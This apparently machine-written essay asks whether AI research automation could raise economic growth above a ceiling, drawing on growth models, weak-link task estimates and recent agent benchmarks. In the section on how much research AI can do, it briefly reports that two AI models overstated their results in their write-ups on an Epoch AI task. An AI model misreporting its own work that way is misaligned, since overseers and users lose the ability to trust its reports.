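Researchers find ideas that improve technology, and better technology raises output. Part of the extra output can buy chips and electricity for more machine researchers, who then find more ideas. Kremer's account of early history describes a similar loop, in which better technology fed more people, who then found more ideas. Falling birth rates broke that loop, but machine researchers could allow higher output to lead to more research again.

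Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the semi-endogenous model with a β of 3, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles just to keep growth constant. Growth accelerates only if effort rises by more than that.

Higher output probably couldn't pay for such an increase in research while people still did most of the production. If capital earns a third of all income and grows in line with output, doubling technology raises output about 2.8-fold. If research receives a constant share of output, each dollar must also buy about 2.8 times as much research. Better technology would therefore have to make the machine researchers much cheaper or more capable.

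If machines also do all the production, a shortage of workers no longer slows growth, and the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, owners reinvest a fifth of that output, and 5 percent of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 3 percent a year. If technology doubles, each dollar of machinery produces 80 cents and the stock grows by 11 percent a year.

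In their review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for very fast growth also depends on reinvesting output in machines that replace workers.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones set out the main possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Growth can become explosive if machines take over every task in making goods and finding ideas. But growth stays bounded if some sectors are hard to improve, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result.

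A newer model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, includes feedback loops between different fields of research. They find that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and within six years the economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result only suggests that growth could accelerate very sharply until some physical limit stopped it.

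Machine researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that for progress to continue at ten times its usual pace, research effort would have to keep growing by 40 percent a year after an initial jump. No country could increase its supply of researchers that fast for long. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026).

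### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Such a loop is most likely to start in AI research, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Economists measure the strength of this effect with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires, so progress accelerates.

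*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The equivalent for the whole economy in Jones's benchmark is only 1/3. If r stayed that high once machines did all the research, and nothing else slowed them down, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. The uncertainty is large, and the machines might have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

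Machines haven't taken over all the research, so the current loop is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated its strength from three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Both research inputs and the efficiency of AI software have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Capability rises by about 6.5 units on an index that combines many AI tests when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
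- **The effect of capability on research.** For the loop to sustain itself, one more unit of capability must make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per unit. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 units since early 2025. That works out at 9 percent per unit, though the researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

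Forecasts of the eventual effect of automating research are more optimistic. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three kinds of improvement would be enough on its own to accelerate progress. It gives odds of about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements and were not calculated from data.

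Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might do little for the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines could get much better at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making software run faster, without getting much better at the messier work that produces most output.

Making machines more capable also differs from adding researchers. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a more capable machine can do more kinds of research task, but the same computing power then has to cover more tasks. More efficient software adds researchers, as population growth does in Jones's model.

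### The weak links in production

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate what automation could do for the whole economy. It models production as many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that one is a poor substitute for another.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one task with another. The March 2026 version uses 0.3, which means that if one task doubles in price relative to another, the amount firms use relative to the other falls by only about 19 percent. At zero, firms would need the two tasks in fixed proportions, while at 1 or above, no task would be essential.

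Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output rises by this factor:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than 1 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and by about 2 percent if it is 0.5.

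Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they assume is a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity at this work multiplies output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of about 19 percent. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

The calculation also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If all the workers and capital that had done cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and output would rise by 78 percent. Over 20 years, that would add 2.9 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.9 points if the workers stayed idle. Added to the usual 2 percent, the larger gain would keep growth well above 3.5 percent for two decades. But the larger gain requires,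 for example, that an accountant can become an equally productive electrician. Either gain would also be a one-time rise in the level of output, not a permanent increase in its growth rate.

Jones has since made the weak links more restrictive. In a Summer 2026 essay, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), machines replace half of all inputs instead of a third, but output still rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2. With 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

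There is reasonable evidence for a low elasticity. The average elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3 in a review of many studies, and between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent ones. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour also reflect machines taking over tasks from people. Spending on computers is also consistent with a low elasticity. It fell from about 4.3 percent of business income around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers had been a good substitute for other inputs, firms should have spent a larger share on them as they got cheaper.

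### Two paths for growth

Jones and Tonetti used the past to calibrate a model of the future. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge which ones machines did in each decade. Across American business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. From this they infer that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

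These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If tasks pass to machines at half the rate it estimated, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In the model, society spends part of its output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines better. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this at two speeds.

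On the slow path, machines keep improving as they have in business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060, people are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

On the fast path, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people was 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Jones (2026), in the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives higher growth on this path, at 13 percent by 2040, but his slow path is almost unchanged.

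Growth exceeds a 3.5 percent ceiling from the start on the fast path, but stays below it for at least the next 50 years on the slow path, even though the model contains no limit on talent. If growth stays low while AI spreads, we will not be able to tell from that alone whether too few people can do research.

#### If some tasks always need people

The two paths eventually depend on whether machines can take over everything:

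| Tasks that always need people | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth explodes after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth explodes by about 2060 |
| 3 percent of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

The last row matters most for the idea of a human limit. Suppose machines become almost infinitely good at 97 percent of tasks, while the other 3 percent always need people. The amount of that remaining work people can do then limits output. All workers move to those tasks and earn nearly all income, leaving little for the owners of machines. From then on, output per person can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining work.

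Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year. They chose this figure by introspection, to be consistent with the small improvement they infer from past data, so it is little more than an informed guess. They think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

Growth of 0.5 percent would be a much tighter limit than 3.5 percent, but it would have little to do with a shortage of engineers. Work that people may keep doing for decades includes caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and rewiring an old building. The limit would also take effect only after a long period of faster growth. On the slow path, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never will.

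The middle row depends on a person-related limit too. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the whole loop in a number Φ. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at a rate n, long-run growth in income per person is:

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

On the slow path Φ is 0.95, so population growth of 1 percent a year gives long-run growth of 19 percent. With a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9 percent, so a small error in Φ changes the result a lot. If the population stopped growing, as the United Nations expects to happen later this century, long-run growth would fall to zero. On the fast path Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

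### Would the weak links last?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI. He points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But in practice, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever tasks were holding back production. If nurses were the scarcest workers, for example, inventing a nursing robot would be extremely profitable.

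Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, and a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He thinks AI may change how easily researchers find and combine ideas, which the model treats as fixed. He doesn't build a model with these features, so his objections show that growth could be faster but not how much faster.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees more about timing. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then limit growth.

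McCluskey is right that a low elasticity slows growth only while some essential tasks remain hard to automate. He also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. But his forecast depends on robots arriving very soon. His main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, and he assumes physical work will follow the same pattern.

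Even if AI does much of the research in a field, the remaining tasks can limit progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models progress in a field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severely the other tasks limit progress. The effect could therefore differ greatly between fields such as software design and cancer treatment. Even if an AI proposed a thousand new drugs in a day, clinical trials would still have to run long enough to show whether patients get better or worse.

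### People and institutions as the bottleneck

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to slow progress even if AI becomes extremely capable. In Cowen (2025), *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he gives the example of an AI that produces good drug ideas ten times as fast. Regulators would still have to approve each drug, so patients would get few of the benefits until the approval process changed.

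He also expects slow-moving sectors to make up a growing share of the economy and pull down average growth, as the shift towards services has done. Government and heavily subsidised services already account for much of the economy, and he doubts that they, universities included, will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, people would be about 16 percent richer after 30 years than without AI, but growth would still be well below 3.5 percent.

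In Cowen's argument, people limit growth even if talent is not scarce. Training more engineers would do little to speed up a regulator or persuade a hospital to change how it works. But this limit is partly a choice. A government could approve drugs faster, and a country that adopted AI more readily would put pressure on the others. Cowen also cites the fact that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent for long. That is a good reason to doubt extreme forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do research, because no earlier economy had them.

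### How much research can AI do?

By late 2026, AI agents were doing a substantial part of the routine work in AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

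Suppose the tasks behind these figures are typical of all research work, and the agents' successes cost nothing and need no checking. If agents do 46 percent of the work, each project takes people 54 percent as long, and the same people can complete about 1.9 times as many projects. At 23 percent they could complete 1.3 times as many, and at 95 percent 20 times as many, so automating the last few tasks increases output far more than automating the first few.

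To raise American technological growth from about 1 percent to 3.5 percent a year, research effort would have to rise at least 3.5-fold. On the same assumptions, AI agents would have to do about 71 percent of the research in every field, not only in AI. Growth would then fall back as ideas became harder to find, unless the agents kept taking over more of the work or grew in number.

The assumptions are generous, because people have to check what agents produce and longer projects are harder than a few hours' work. Epoch AI tested a more demanding task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results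 in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

AI has done better on tests of research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models released in 2025 had done so about half the time.

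At least some important parts of AI research therefore still required capable people in late 2026. But the share of tasks that agents completed at OpenAI had doubled in seven months, so the third premise looks much weaker than it would have a few years earlier.

### Why one fast quarter proves little

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That rate is above the proposed ceiling but doesn't refute it.

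An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if a quarter's pace continued. The economy grew by about 1.1 percent in three months. If it grew at an annual rate of 2 percent for the next 39 quarters, its ten-year average would be less than 2.1 percent.

Quarterly growth is also volatile. Müller and Watson put the standard deviation of yearly growth since the war at 2.4 percentage points. If quarters were independent of one another, the standard deviation of quarterly growth, expressed at an annual rate, would be about 4.8 points. Even if growth averaged 2 percent, the economy would then grow at an annual rate of at least 4.3 percent in nearly a third of quarters. The true proportion is probably somewhat lower, because good quarters tend to follow one another.

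Part of the 4.3 percent growth in total output came from companies building AI data centres, which count towards output as soon as they are built, whether or not they make anyone more productive. Output per hour is a better guide, and it was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. TFP probably grew more slowly, because growth in output per hour also includes the effect of more capital per worker.

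Economists' growth forecasts, such as the IMF's 2.1 percent for advanced economies in 2026, don't suggest a sharp break either. Forecasts of AI's effect over a decade vary more. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points. Even the larger gain would raise technological growth of 1 percent a year to only 1.7 percent.

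The third-quarter rate is close to the 4.2 percent at which Jones and Tonetti's fast path begins, but their figure is for lasting growth in income per person, and output per hour was growing only half as fast. If the economy were on that path, growth in output per hour should soon rise well above 2 percent and keep rising, and income per person should be growing by more than 6 percent a year by 2030.
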